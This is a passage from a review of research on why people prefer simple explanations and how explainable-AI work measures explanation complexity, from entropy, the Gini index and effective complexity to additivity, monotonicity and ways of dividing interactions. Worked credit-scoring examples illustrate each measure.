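People may prefer simple explanations because they think them more probable, or for some other reason. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tried to find out which in two studies of 233 people each. Participants rated one-disease and two-disease explanations from 0 to 100 for either how probable or how satisfying they were. In the first study, they also estimated how common the diseases were and how likely the diseases were to produce the symptoms. Even when the analysis adjusted for these estimates, the one-disease explanation scored about 28 points higher on both scales.

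The second study gave participants the numbers, taken from the first group's answers. The advantage of the simple explanation fell to 13 points for probability but only to 24 for satisfaction, a change that was not statistically significant. Simplicity seems to make an explanation satisfying partly for reasons unrelated to its probability. Readers in a satisfaction survey may therefore rate a short explanation higher even if they don't think it much more likely to be correct.

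People may prefer simple explanations because they like efficiency in general. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments by Ori Friedman and colleagues, with 2,820 participants in total. Participants judged simple and complex methods of producing an outcome, either as explanations of why it happened or as ways to bring it about. Their preferences were similar in both kinds of judgment.

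Another possible reason is that people overlook absent causes. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo give the example of a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, while worn gears would cause only the slowness and a winding malfunction only the skipping. Suppose each problem is independently present in 80 percent of clocks. The probability that a clock has misplaced spring-plugs and neither of the other problems is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 percent. The probability that it has only the other two problems is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 percent, so the complex explanation is four times as probable. Someone who ignores the absences will compare 80 percent with 64 percent and choose the simple explanation.

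In three studies with 982 participants, people tended to ignore absences even when the explanations stated them. The error shrank when an absence was necessary for the effects, or when the experimenters described it as a cause with effects of its own.

The distinction also affects how large the bias in Lombrozo's original experiment looks. In her most extreme condition, 50 of the 750 aliens had the single disease, and 610 and 620 had the two diseases in the pair. She calculated odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the pair without assuming that the diseases an option didn't name were absent, which she considered the more cautious test. If she had assumed they were absent, the pair would have been about 290 times as probable as the single disease.

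### Conditions that weaken or reverse the preference

In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo had 544 adults read one simple and one complex explanation with one of three causal structures. The preference for simplicity was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects. It was modest when a single effect could come from one cause or from two that were sufficient only together. It reversed when each of the two causes was sufficient alone, so people preferred the explanation with two causes. For instance, people might think frost and disease explain a plant's death better than drought does, even if either frost or disease would have killed it.

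Liquin and Lombrozo specified how common the causes were and how reliably they worked, and made these figures equal for the two explanations. This weakened the preference for simplicity and sometimes reversed the preference for complexity, so assumptions about probability seem to account for part of both preferences.

Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, propose that people use two opposing rules of thumb. People assume that simpler sets of causes are more probable before the evidence is considered, and that more complex ones are more likely to produce that evidence. In the first study, 71 participants read about diseases that "can cause" symptoms in elves and other creatures. Some judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease or the other two. On a scale from −5 for the single disease to 5 for the pair,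 they averaged −2.19. Others judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms, and averaged 1.41 in favour of the pair.

The evidence for the second rule is mixed. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found the opposite, with participants rating the single disease as more likely to produce both symptoms. They then reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to wording that implied different things about whether the symptoms occur independently.

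Johnson and colleagues also predicted that people would prefer simple explanations less strongly when causes don't always produce their effects. They tested this with 66 participants, on a scale where −5 was the strongest preference for a single disease over a pair. The average was −3.81 when diseases always caused their symptoms. It was −3.00 when each disease in the pair caused its symptom 90 percent of the time and the single disease caused both symptoms 80 percent of the time, so that the two explanations accounted for the symptoms about equally well (0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.8). When the causes were even less reliable, the average was about −2.5.

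The preference for simple explanations also depended on the subject matter. In a study with 390 participants, people preferred a single cause in every condition, but they were more willing to accept several causes for social systems, such as volleyball teams, than for physical ones, such as ultraviolet waves. When causes always worked, the average preference was −2.76 for physical systems and −1.81 for social ones, with negative scores favoring the single cause. When causes were unreliable, the averages were −2.15 and −1.22. Lending decisions could fit either category, since a scoring model is a mechanism but concerns people's conduct.

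### Everyday explanations and complexity matching

When people read ordinary explanations of real events, they may prefer more complex ones. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, describe an experiment by Zemla and colleagues (2017) about why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an explanation that combined the two.

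Zemla and colleagues had first collected explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for accessible answers. Longer explanations and those with more causal mechanisms got higher quality ratings. However, the forum's explanations differed in many ways besides complexity. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* notes that how expert the writer seemed also affected the ratings. The experiment with combined answers is better evidence because the same text appeared alone and in combination, though the combined answer was also longer.

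Lim and Oppenheimer suggest that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event. They wrote four scenarios about a company, a university, a baseball team and an employee, each with either one detail or three. For example, the university was having a great year because it had entered a list of the top twenty, or because of that and two other successes. In the first study, 286 participants expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when the event had three details than when it had one (5.59 versus 4.95 on a nine-point scale). In a fourth study, with 253 participants, the number of details stayed the same, but some events mixed good and bad news. Participants expected these mixed events to need more complex explanations than uniformly good or bad ones (5.67 versus 5.15).

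The researchers also had 201 people write their own explanations. Explanations of events with three details averaged 31 words, compared with 26 for events with one detail, and independent raters judged them more complex. But they contained almost the same number of causes on average, 1.29 compared with 1.26. The raters' complexity judgments correlated at 0.87 with word count, so the judgments may have reflected elaboration more than the number of causes.

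When 523 other people rated a selection of these explanations, each extra point of complexity (on the raters' ten-point scale) raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for complex events and 0.24 points for simple ones. The larger effect for complex events supports matching, but a pure matching account wouldn't predict that people would prefer more complex explanations even for simple events. Together with the results from Zemla and colleagues, these ratings make it hard to treat the 96 percent in the alien task as evidence of a general preference for short explanations.

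### Abstracted explanations from an artificial agent

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, tested explanations of a computer system's conclusions. The system, called Consensus, reasons with logical rules and can infer, for example, that a ship is fishing illegally. It keeps a record of every step in its reasoning, which is hard for most people to read. The researchers used three rules to shorten the record:

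- *Flatten Logic* removes trivial logical steps and restatements of given facts.
- *Flatten Rules* removes the general rules that connect facts to conclusions.
- *Filter Knowledge* removes background facts.

In one experiment, researchers recruited 123 online participants and analysed the answers of 111. Each participant saw six pairs of explanations of weather events or maritime activity, with a shorter and a longer version side by side. Participants rated both versions on whether they understood the prediction and whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed, satisfying, complete and trustworthy.

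Participants generally rated the longer version higher, but not when the extra material was trivial. Restoring the logical steps that Flatten Logic had removed made no significant difference, and many participants called the result repetitive. Restoring background facts also made no significant difference in one comparison. In a heatwave example, the added fact was that 35 degrees is greater than 24 and 25, which participants considered common sense. In other scenarios, they valued the background, such as the humidity behind a prediction of thunderstorm asthma.

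The general rules, which appeared as footnotes, helped more consistently. Participants said the rules connected the separate facts, and one found an explanation of fog disjointed without them. Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. One of them said a footnote defining illegal fishing was needed because the legal definition doesn't require any fish. Blom and colleagues conclude that coherence and the relevance of particular information matter more than simplicity or complexity as such.

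This conclusion rests largely on the comments, because the versions with connecting rules were also longer. Blom and colleagues measured complexity by counting all causes, but people in Pacer and Lombrozo's experiments did not follow that measure. In Blom and colleagues' system, the unexplained causes are the given facts and the background facts. Removing a connecting rule shortens the explanation without changing the number of unexplained causes, so people could prefer to keep the rules and still prefer few unexplained causes.

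### Applying the results to model explanations

Readers of a model's explanation usually start with less knowledge than the participants in the alien task. Those participants read what each disease does before they chose an explanation, so the explanation only had to identify the diseases Treda had. A loan applicant doesn't know how the bank's model works and has to learn it from the explanation. None of these experiments tested whether people could learn how a system works from an explanation, for instance by asking them to predict its output in a new case. Blom and colleagues did study explanations of a machine's reasoning, but they measured how people rated the explanations and did not test whether people made better decisions with them.

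In the alien task, people also have to choose between rival explanations. A letter with three reasons for refusing a loan and a letter with six are usually not rivals, because the shorter list is part of the longer one and both can be true of the model. The experiment with combined answers about China's population is a closer comparison, and people in it preferred more causes. The preference for one disease over two is therefore weak evidence that applicants would rather have three reasons than six.

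The alien task is more relevant when two post-hoc explanations of a model contradict each other. Suppose one analyst says the bank's model responds mainly to a single feature, and another says it responds to two others. Readers might believe the single-feature account even if it reproduces the model's decisions less well. Lombrozo's fourth experiment suggests countering this by stating directly how often each account agrees with the model. However, her participants received disease frequencies, and fidelity figures might not have the same effect.

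The preference for few unexplained causes could also conflict with fidelity. Suppose an applicant lost her job, which led to both a late payment and high use of credit. She might find a letter that traces both problems to the job loss more satisfying than one that lists them separately. But if the model has no information about job losses, the first letter explains her financial trouble rather than the model's decision, and the second is more faithful to the model.

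## Measures of size and concentration

Psychologists measured the simplicity of explanations by counting causes. Researchers who build or explain models also usually count parts, because a computer can do this for thousands of explanations without anyone reading them. For a linear formula, they count the features with non-zero weights. For a decision tree, they count the nodes or the leaves (the endpoints where the tree gives an output), or measure the depth, which is the largest number of questions between the top and a leaf. For a set of rules, they count the rules or the conditions in each rule.

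In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) call such counts a rough approximation of how comprehensible a model is. None of the works they reviewed had tested how long people need to understand an explanation.

For other kinds of explanation, researchers count other things, such as the words in a text or the examples shown to the user. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, some researchers compress the explanation and measure the file in bytes, which is close to measuring description length. Another variant penalizes only the parts beyond a set number. This variant best fits the argument from limited memory, which gives no reason to prefer two parts to three.

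### The same rule in different forms

Counts are useful for comparing two trees, but not for comparing a tree with a formula. For example, under the rule described earlier, the bank refuses anyone who meets at least two of three conditions. The bank can write this rule in several ways without changing which applicants it refuses.

| Form | Size |
|---|---|
| Points card: one point per condition, refuse at two points | 3 non-zero weights |
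| Three rules, each refusing people who meet a given pair of conditions | 6 conditions |
| Decision tree | 5 questions, 6 leaves, depth 3 |

The numbers 3, 6 and 5 count different things, so they don't show which form is easiest to use. The points card has the fewest parts but requires addition, while the tree has more parts but requires answers to at most three questions. Guidotti and colleagues write that a tree usually repeats the same outcome on several leaves and can contain insignificant branches, which rules leave out. They conclude that even when a tree and a set of rules are equivalent, judging one to be more complex can be very subjective.

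Different counts can also rank two models of the same type differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) gives tree depth as an example of a measure that needs no human subjects, with shallower trees considered more explainable. A tree with seven questions has a depth of three if it branches evenly, but a depth of seven if each question settles some cases and passes the rest to the next. If each question in the deeper tree settles half of the remaining cases, the average case takes about two questions, compared with three in the shallower tree.

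### Conditions checked per case

Total size can be especially misleading for an ordered list of rules, because a reader looking up the outcome for one case stops at the first rule that fits. Suppose a bank's list has ten rules with two conditions each, and every applicant fits exactly one rule. One rule fits 82 percent of applicants, and the other nine fit 2 percent each. The list has 20 conditions in any order, but a reader who checks both conditions of each rule checks an average of 3.8 conditions if the common rule comes first and 18.2 if it comes last.

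Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the average number of conditions checked is a better measure for such lists than the total, although they describe it as measuring the explanation of the list more than the list itself. The average also depends on the mix of applicants, so it can change even if the model doesn't. The total is a better measure for an auditor who wants to know everything the bank might do, because she has to read all 20 conditions.

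### Entropy of an attribution

Feature attributions often give every feature a non-zero score, even if most of the scores are tiny. Counting the non-zero scores may then just give the number of features in the model. The alternative is to measure how concentrated the attribution is on a few features.

Consider two explanations, A and B, of credit scores from models with 40 features. A gives one feature 90 percent of the total attribution and ten others 1 percent each. B gives three features a third each. B is simpler by feature count because it includes three features and A includes eleven.

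Bhatt and colleagues instead use entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. They first ignore the sign of each attribution aᵢ and convert it into a share of the total, and then combine the shares:

pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one feature has the entire attribution, and it is highest when all features have equal shares. For A,

H = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 10 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.56,

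and for B, H = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. By entropy, A is simpler.

Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. This number is 1.7 for A and 3 for B. A's ten small features together have only a tenth of the attribution but account for about four fifths of the entropy.

The two rankings suit different readers. An applicant who wants to know the main reason for her score learns it faster from A. An applicant who wants to check every item for errors in her record has eleven to check with A and only three with B.

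A compromise is to count only the features above a threshold. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that process documents, includes a measure of this kind. With a threshold of 5 percent, A has one feature and B has three, but with a threshold of half a percent, A has eleven again. The choice of threshold therefore determines which explanation is simpler. Dembinsky and colleagues mention a study that avoided choosing a single threshold by combining the counts at many thresholds.

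### The Gini index

Chalasani and colleagues (2020) measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists devised to measure inequality of wealth. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives the formula. With N features sorted from the smallest share p₁ to the largest pN,

G = 1 − 2 Σ pₖ (N − k + ½) / N.

A higher value means more concentration, so a simple explanation has low entropy but a high Gini index. The formula is easier to interpret in another form. Rank the features from the largest share down, and let r be the average rank, with each feature weighted by its share. Then

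G = 1 − (2r − 1) / N.

The average rank is 1.55 for A and 2 for B. With 40 features, the Gini index is 0.948 for A and 0.925 for B, so A is simpler by this measure, as it is by entropy.

The result depends on whether N includes features with a share of zero. Computed only over the features each explanation names, the index is 0.81 for A and 0 for B, because B's three shares are equal. Adding 37 zeros raises B's score from 0 to 0.925 without changing anything the applicant would read. Zeros don't affect entropy, but the version in *DocXEval* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means an even spread over all the features, so it also depends on the number of features.

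Entropy and the Gini index can also order explanations differently. Suppose a third explanation gives one feature 90 percent and divides the remaining 10 percent equally among thirty others. Its entropy is 0.67, so it is still simpler than B by that measure. But its Gini index is 0.898, which makes it less simple than B, because the thirty small features increase the average rank.

Neither number has an obvious cut-off. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures come with a threshold for a good explanation, and they recommend comparing scores with those of naive or random explanations. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for neural networks that predict which decade a map of yearly temperatures comes from. An explanation of one prediction gives a number to each of the map's 13,680 points, so its entropy can be as high as 9.5.

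Researchers scored each explanation method by how much it improved on a random explanation. Methods that estimate how much each point contributed to the prediction did well on both complexity and fidelity. Methods that show how sensitive the prediction is to each point did worse on both. Choosing a method that gives simpler explanations therefore doesn't always mean giving up fidelity.

### Effective complexity

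Entropy and the Gini index use only the attribution. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a measure that also uses the model. They rank the features by the size of their attributions, fix the top k at the applicant's values and let the others vary. They then calculate the expected loss, which is how far the model's output moves from the original on average, by whatever measure of error the researcher has chosen. Effective complexity is the smallest k that keeps the expected loss below a chosen tolerance ε:

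k* = min k such that E[loss(f(x), f(top k fixed, others varying))] < ε.

Computing it for A and B requires a model for each. Suppose each explanation exactly describes a scorecard on which the applicant meets every listed condition and scores 100 points. A's scorecard gives 90 points for one condition and 1 point for each of ten others. B's splits the 100 points equally among three conditions. Suppose also that half of all applicants meet any given condition, independently of the others. The loss is the difference in points.

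If the bank knows only that the applicant meets A's main condition, the other ten conditions contribute on average 5 points less than she actually gets for them. With a tolerance of 6 points, A's effective complexity is therefore 1. B's is 3, since leaving out even one condition causes an expected loss of nearly 17 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, A's effective complexity rises to 8 and B's stays at 3.

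| Measure | A | B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features named | 11 | 3 | B |
| Features above 5 percent | 1 | 3 | A |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 1.10 | A |
| Gini index, 40 features | 0.948 | 0.925 | A |
| Effective complexity, tolerance of 6 points | 1 | 3 | A |
| Effective complexity, tolerance of 2 points | 8 | 3 | B |

The tolerance has a more concrete meaning than a threshold on attributions, because a bank can say how large an error, in points, would matter to it. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez point out that ignoring small effects makes an explanation less exact but more widely applicable, since it holds whatever values the ignored features take. Because the measure lets the ignored features vary together, it can detect two features that matter only in combination, which a test of one feature at a time could miss.

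Other researchers have used the name "effective complexity" for different measures. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), it is the number of attributions above a threshold, which doesn't involve running the model. *DocXEval* tests the model's output but divides the result by the total number of features. A figure for effective complexity is therefore hard to interpret without its definition.

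### Comparing different types of explanation

A review of measures has to cover other types of explanation as well as attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the measures in their review into 41 groups, of which 18 directly concern fidelity and 5 concern parsimony, their name for simplicity.

| Group | What it measures | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Number of parts, or the entropy or Gini index of an attribution | 51 |
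| Overlap | How often several rules cover the same case or repeat the same conditions | 5 |
| Cohesion | Whether the highlighted parts of an image or time series form a compact or smooth region | 2 |
| Minimality | How few features a counterfactual changes, and by how much | 25 |
| Input mutual information | How much detail from the input the explanation's features keep | 1 |

A counterfactual is an altered version of a case that would get a different output. Under the two-feature loan formula, the applicant with 90 percent credit use and two years in her job would be accepted if she cut her credit use to 76 percent, or if she cut it to 80 percent and stayed in her job for another year. The first option changes fewer features, but the second requires a smaller cut in credit use. Minimality covers both the number of features changed and the size of the changes, so two researchers could apply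 it and choose different counterfactuals.

Comparing different types of explanation is also difficult because they produce lists of different lengths. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares explanations that score single words (or pieces of words), pairs of words, and pairs of phrases. The language models it studies take two texts, such as a claim and the evidence for it, and compare them. If one text has 15 words and the other has 8, there are 23 single words but 120 pairs with one word from each text. The highest possible entropy is 3.1 for the words and 4.8 for the pairs, so pairs could look more complex only because there are more of them.

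Sun and colleagues therefore gave all the lists for a given input the same length, set by the number of phrase pairs found for that input. They kept the top items, rescaled their scores to add up to one, and calculated the entropy. By this measure, single words and phrase pairs were simpler than word pairs.

The adjustment makes the entropies comparable but changes what they measure. Cutting explanation A to its top three features lowers its entropy from 0.56 to 0.12, because most of the small features are gone. The items also still differ in size. Three pairs of phrases may contain twenty words, many more than three single words. Sun and colleagues equalized the number of distinct words for their fidelity tests, but only the number of items for complexity. An explanation made of pairs of phrases can therefore have low entropy and still give the reader a lot to read.

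### Information that the measures ignore

These attribution measures all ignore whether a feature raised or lowered the score. The attributions for an applicant whose high credit use and late payment each added 20 points of risk have the same entropy as those for an applicant whose credit use added 20 points and whose long employment subtracted 20. The second applicant has to understand that the two contributions cancel out. Entropy and the Gini index also don't show whether two features contributed separately or through an interaction. If an attribution divides an interaction's effect equally between two features, the result looks the same as two equal, independent effects.

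The measures also don't account for what the features mean. "Late payment in March" and "third principal component" each count as one feature, though only a statistician would recognize the second as a weighted mixture of the original features. Nor can anyone calculate from the attribution alone which items a particular reader has learned to treat as one cognitive chunk. The scores also don't depend on how the explanation is displayed. On Bommer and colleagues' maps, 500 highlighted points have the same entropy whether they form one patch of ocean or are scattered across the globe, as long as their shares are the same. Measures of cohesion address this problem, but Dembinsky and colleagues found only two publications that proposed them.

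The number of examples in an explanation also doesn't measure how well they represent the model's behavior. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez compared three methods of explaining a network that reads handwritten digits, each of which showed six typical images per digit. The explanations were equally simple by count, but the average mismatch between the digit being explained and the model's predictions for the chosen images ranged from 0.04 to 0.70. The method with the lowest mismatch also chose the least varied images, so a reader might wrongly infer that the model expects every 4 to be open at the top.

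### Agreement with human judgement

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez intend their measures to help researchers choose a few explanations for a user study, not to replace the study. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise regard parsimony scores as useful proxies that can't establish whether an explanation is accessible or helpful. But even the choice of candidates for a study depends on the measure. Researchers would keep explanation A if they chose by entropy, but B if they chose by the number of features.

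In Lim and Oppenheimer's study, raters seemed to judge an explanation's complexity more by its length than by its number of causes. The study used short written accounts of events, so it doesn't test whether entropy or the Gini index matches people's judgements of how complex an attribution is.

Sun and colleagues used a neural network in place of a human reader, training it to predict the original model's outputs with the help of the explanations. Pairs of phrases helped it most. Single words also had low entropy but helped less, so low entropy was not enough to make an explanation useful to the network. A network can easily process long lists that would tire a person.

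### High scores for useless explanations

The easiest way to get a perfect score for simplicity is to name one feature, whether or not the model uses it. In A's scorecard, 29 of the 40 features have no effect. An explanation that gives the whole attribution to the condition worth 90 points gets a perfect score, but so does one that gives it all to the applicant's postcode, which the scorecard ignores.

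The comparison can also include two measures of fidelity. Bhatt and colleagues reset features to a reference value and check whether the change in the output correlates with the attributions. In the table below, this means removing one condition at a time. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez count the features that have an effect but get no attribution, or get an attribution but have no effect.

| Explanation | Features named | Entropy | Gini index | Correlation | Mismatches |
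|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in full | 11 | 0.56 | 0.948 | 1 | 0 |
| Main condition only | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.9995 | 10 |
| Postcode only | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | −0.03 | 12 |

The second and third explanations both get the best possible simplicity score, although one gives the main reason and the other is worthless. Correlation distinguishes them clearly, but the number of mismatches barely does, because it counts a missing 90-point condition the same as a missing 1-point condition. Reading a simplicity score alongside a fidelity score therefore helps only if the fidelity score is sensitive to the errors that matter.

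A misleading explanation is less likely to score well on effective complexity, because this measure tests the model. With a tolerance of 6 points, the explanation that names the main condition scores 1. The one that names the postcode needs at least two features and perhaps all 40, depending on how the software orders the 39 features tied at zero. The threshold version in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* does not test the model and gives both explanations a score of 1.

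Dembinsky and colleagues warn that some methods build a measure into the procedure that generates the explanation, so the measure is no longer an independent test. This can matter even when nobody is trying to cheat. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, designed procedures that combine several attributions and guarantee that the result has no higher entropy than any of them. In their two-feature example, one method assigns −1 and 0 and another assigns 0 and 1. Each attribution has an entropy of 0, but their average, −0.5 and 0.5, has the highest entropy possible for two features. To satisfy the guarantee, the combined explanation can assign a nonzero value to only one feature. If the model uses both, the explanation scores better because it omits one of them.

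Fidelity scores can mislead as well. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists had written parts of a medieval Bible, using ten features of the handwriting and layout. They explained one prediction with LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour around a single case. Before doing so, they simplified the features in different ways and measured how much information about the originals remained. Replacing three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value reduced this measure from 8.80 to 3.70. Grouping each feature's values into ranges reduced it to 0.92, making this the simplest version.

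The version with meaningless values had the best fit score, 0.39, compared with 0.13 for the original features and 0.09 for the ranges. But in the case the researchers examined, that version had destroyed a feature the tree relied on, and LIME showed some evidence as pointing in the wrong direction. The explanation based on ranges had the worst fit score but agreed better with the tree's actual rules. The researchers could discover this because the tree had at most five levels and they could read its rules themselves.

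## Additivity and monotonicity as measurable properties

Counting the parts of an explanation doesn't show how they combine. A list of ten features that each add a fixed number of points is as long as a list of ten features whose effects depend on one another, but a reader can understand each feature in the first list separately. Additivity and monotonicity describe how features affect the output, and researchers can define both exactly without consulting readers.

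### Formal definitions

A model f with p features is additive if there are a constant f₀ and one curve per feature such that, for every case,

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, define features j and k as not interacting if the model f is the sum of two functions, one that ignores j and one that ignores k. A model is additive if no pair of its features interacts. Moving a feature from one value to another then changes the output by the same amount, whatever the other features are.

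Additivity makes a model simple by letting the reader study each feature separately. Five features with ten possible values each have 100,000 combinations, but an additive model needs only one number for each of the 50 feature values, plus a constant. People's limited memory is another reason to favor additivity, since interactions require them to consider several variables together.

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) defines a model as monotonically increasing in a feature if raising that feature's value, with all other features fixed, never lowers the output. The paper's example is a decreasing relationship, in which the price of a used car should never rise with the distance driven if everything else stays the same.

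Monotonicity makes a model simpler because a reader can remember an effect as "more of this, more risk" instead of remembering a number or a curve. The reader can also reason from one case to another. Suppose a bank uses a model in which predicted risk never falls as credit use rises. If the bank refuses an applicant who uses 60 percent of her credit because of her predicted risk, it would also refuse an otherwise identical applicant who uses 70 percent. Gupta and colleagues describe monotonicity as a way to choose a "semantically simpler" function.

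Neither additivity nor monotonicity implies the other. The function x² is additive because it has only one feature, but it isn't monotone between −1 and 1, where it falls and then rises. The small loan tree described earlier is monotone in both features but not additive. When a model has both properties, raising a feature moves the output in one direction, by an amount that doesn't depend on the other features. Schneider and colleagues caution that even a model with few features, few interactions and few non-monotone effects can still be complex.

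### Agreement with prior beliefs

Ustun and Rudin give a different reason for wanting monotone models. They cite the computer scientist Stefan Rüping, who warned that people tend to find a fact understandable if they already know it. His example, "rhinoceroses can fly", is easy to understand, but nobody would believe it. Ustun and Rudin add that correlations between variables often give the coefficients of a linear model signs that experts reject, so researchers impose monotonicity to make the direction of each effect match the experts' views.

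A linear model is already monotone in every feature, so a monotonicity constraint can only rule out one direction for a feature's effect. The constrained model may be easier to accept because it agrees with what people already believe, but its form is no simpler.

Monotonicity and agreement with people's expectations are separate properties. A model in which every extra late payment lowers the risk is monotone and takes one sentence to describe, but a loan officer would find it absurd. A doctor may readily accept a model in which both very low and very high body weight raise the risk of death, although that effect is not monotone. If an experiment compares a monotone model that matches people's expectations with a non-monotone one that doesn't, the result can't show which of the two properties helped.

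Much of the technical work on monotonicity concerns plausibility. *ParamBoost* (2026), which models how people choose between ways of travelling, constrains its curves so that a longer journey always makes an option less attractive, as behavioural theory predicts.

Chen and Zhang (2023) also defend monotonicity on grounds of fairness in *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society*. They extend it to pairs of features, so that a recent late payment must count at least as heavily as an older one. They would enforce this even if the data suggested the opposite, because a lender should not hold old mistakes against people more than new ones. Such a constraint rests on a view about how to treat applicants, whether or not it makes the model easier to follow.

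### Main effects and interactions

Researchers measure how far a model is from additive by splitting it into a sum of terms. *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) starts with a constant, then adds one curve per feature, one surface per pair of features, and so on up to a term that involves all of them. The curves are the main effects, and the terms that involve two or more features are interactions. A model with ten features can have 1,024 terms, including 10 main effects and 45 pairwise interactions.

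The split isn't unique without a further rule. For example,

x₁x₂ = (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) + x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The left side looks like a pure interaction, while the right side has an interaction and two rising main effects. A common rule for independent features requires every interaction to average zero over each of its features. The left side obeys this rule if both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the right side obeys it if they are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Whether a product contains main effects therefore depends on the population of cases as well as the formula.

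Under this rule, the main effect of a feature at a given value is the average output for cases with that value, minus the overall average. The variances of the components then add up to the variance of the model's output, so researchers can calculate each component's share of that variance.

### A monotone explanation of a non-monotone model

Consider the model

f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂,

where the two features are independent and uniform on the range from −1 to 1. The average of 2x₁x₂ is zero whenever either feature is held fixed, so this term is pure interaction. The main effect of x₁ is x₁ itself, and the main effect of x₂ is zero everywhere.

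The additive explanation with the smallest average squared error is therefore x₁ alone. Adding any other curve of x₁ or x₂ would increase the error, because no such curve correlates with the interaction. The variance of x₁ is 1/3 and the variance of 2x₁x₂ is 4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 4/9. The total is 7/9, so the share of variance left unexplained is (4/9) / (7/9) = 4/7, or 57 percent.

The explanation is also wrong in some cases about the direction of the effect, because it shows the output always rising with x₁. In the model, raising x₁ by one unit changes the output by 1 + 2x₂, which is negative whenever x₂ is below −0.5. This happens in a quarter of cases. Suppose x₁ represents credit use and the output represents risk. An applicant in that quarter who follows the explanation and reduces her credit use will raise her predicted risk.

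The explanation is also misleading about x₂. Raising x₂ raises the output if x₁ is positive and lowers it if x₁ is negative. These effects cancel out in the average, so the curve for x₂ is flat, which makes the feature look irrelevant.

So the additive explanation is monotone in both features, while the model is monotone in neither. Someone who checked only the explanation would conclude that the model was as simple as possible. Molnar and colleagues show the problem in simulated data by plotting each case's curve next to the average curve. As the interactions became stronger, the average represented the individual curves less well. In the example here, the individual curves are straight lines with slopes from −1 to 3, and their average has a slope of 1.

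### How additive methods divide an interaction

If a model has interactions, no additive explanation can reproduce it exactly, and methods differ in what they do with the part that doesn't fit. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compare several methods, including these three:

- Partial dependence sets one feature to a chosen value in every case, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the model's outputs. Repeating this for many values gives a curve.
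- Shapley values explain one case at a time. They bring in the features one by one, averaging over the missing ones, and record how much each changes the output. Because the result depends on the order, they take the mean over all orders.
- A distilled additive model is a new additive model that a researcher trains to imitate the original model's outputs as closely as possible.

Partial dependence gives a feature only the part of an interaction that remains after averaging over the other features. Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the features involved. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) proves this for the version that averages missing features over their overall distribution. Distillation includes interactions in the curves to the extent that doing so improves the fit to the data.

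The table below applies the methods to f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂. The last column drops the assumption that the features are independent and has x₂ always equal to x₁. Each contribution includes any constant needed to make its average zero.

| Method | Independent features: x₁; x₂ | x₂ always equal to x₁: x₁; x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x₁; 0 | x₁; 0 |
| Shapley values | x₁ + x₁x₂; x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₁² − 1/3; x₁² − 1/3 |
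| Distilled additive model | x₁; 0 | Any two curves that add up to x₁ + 2x₁² − 2/3 |

With independent features, partial dependence and distillation give the same curve for x₁. Shapley values for x₁ differ from case to case, but averaging them at each value of x₁ also gives this curve. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model's output is −1. The Shapley values are 0 for the first feature and −1 for the second, which sum to that output. The additive curves give 1 and 0, so they predict an output of 1.

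When x₂ always equals x₁, the output is x₁ + 2x₁². Distillation and Shapley values reproduce this exactly, but partial dependence still gives x₁ and misses 52 percent of the variance because it averages over combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Distillation, however, can't determine from the data how to divide the curve between the two identical features.

Tan and colleagues showed this effect with bicycle rental data. They doubled the number of rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees and retrained a neural network. The data also included the "feeling" temperature, which had a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature. The distilled explanation showed a bump in the curves for both features, although the researchers had tied the change to only one.

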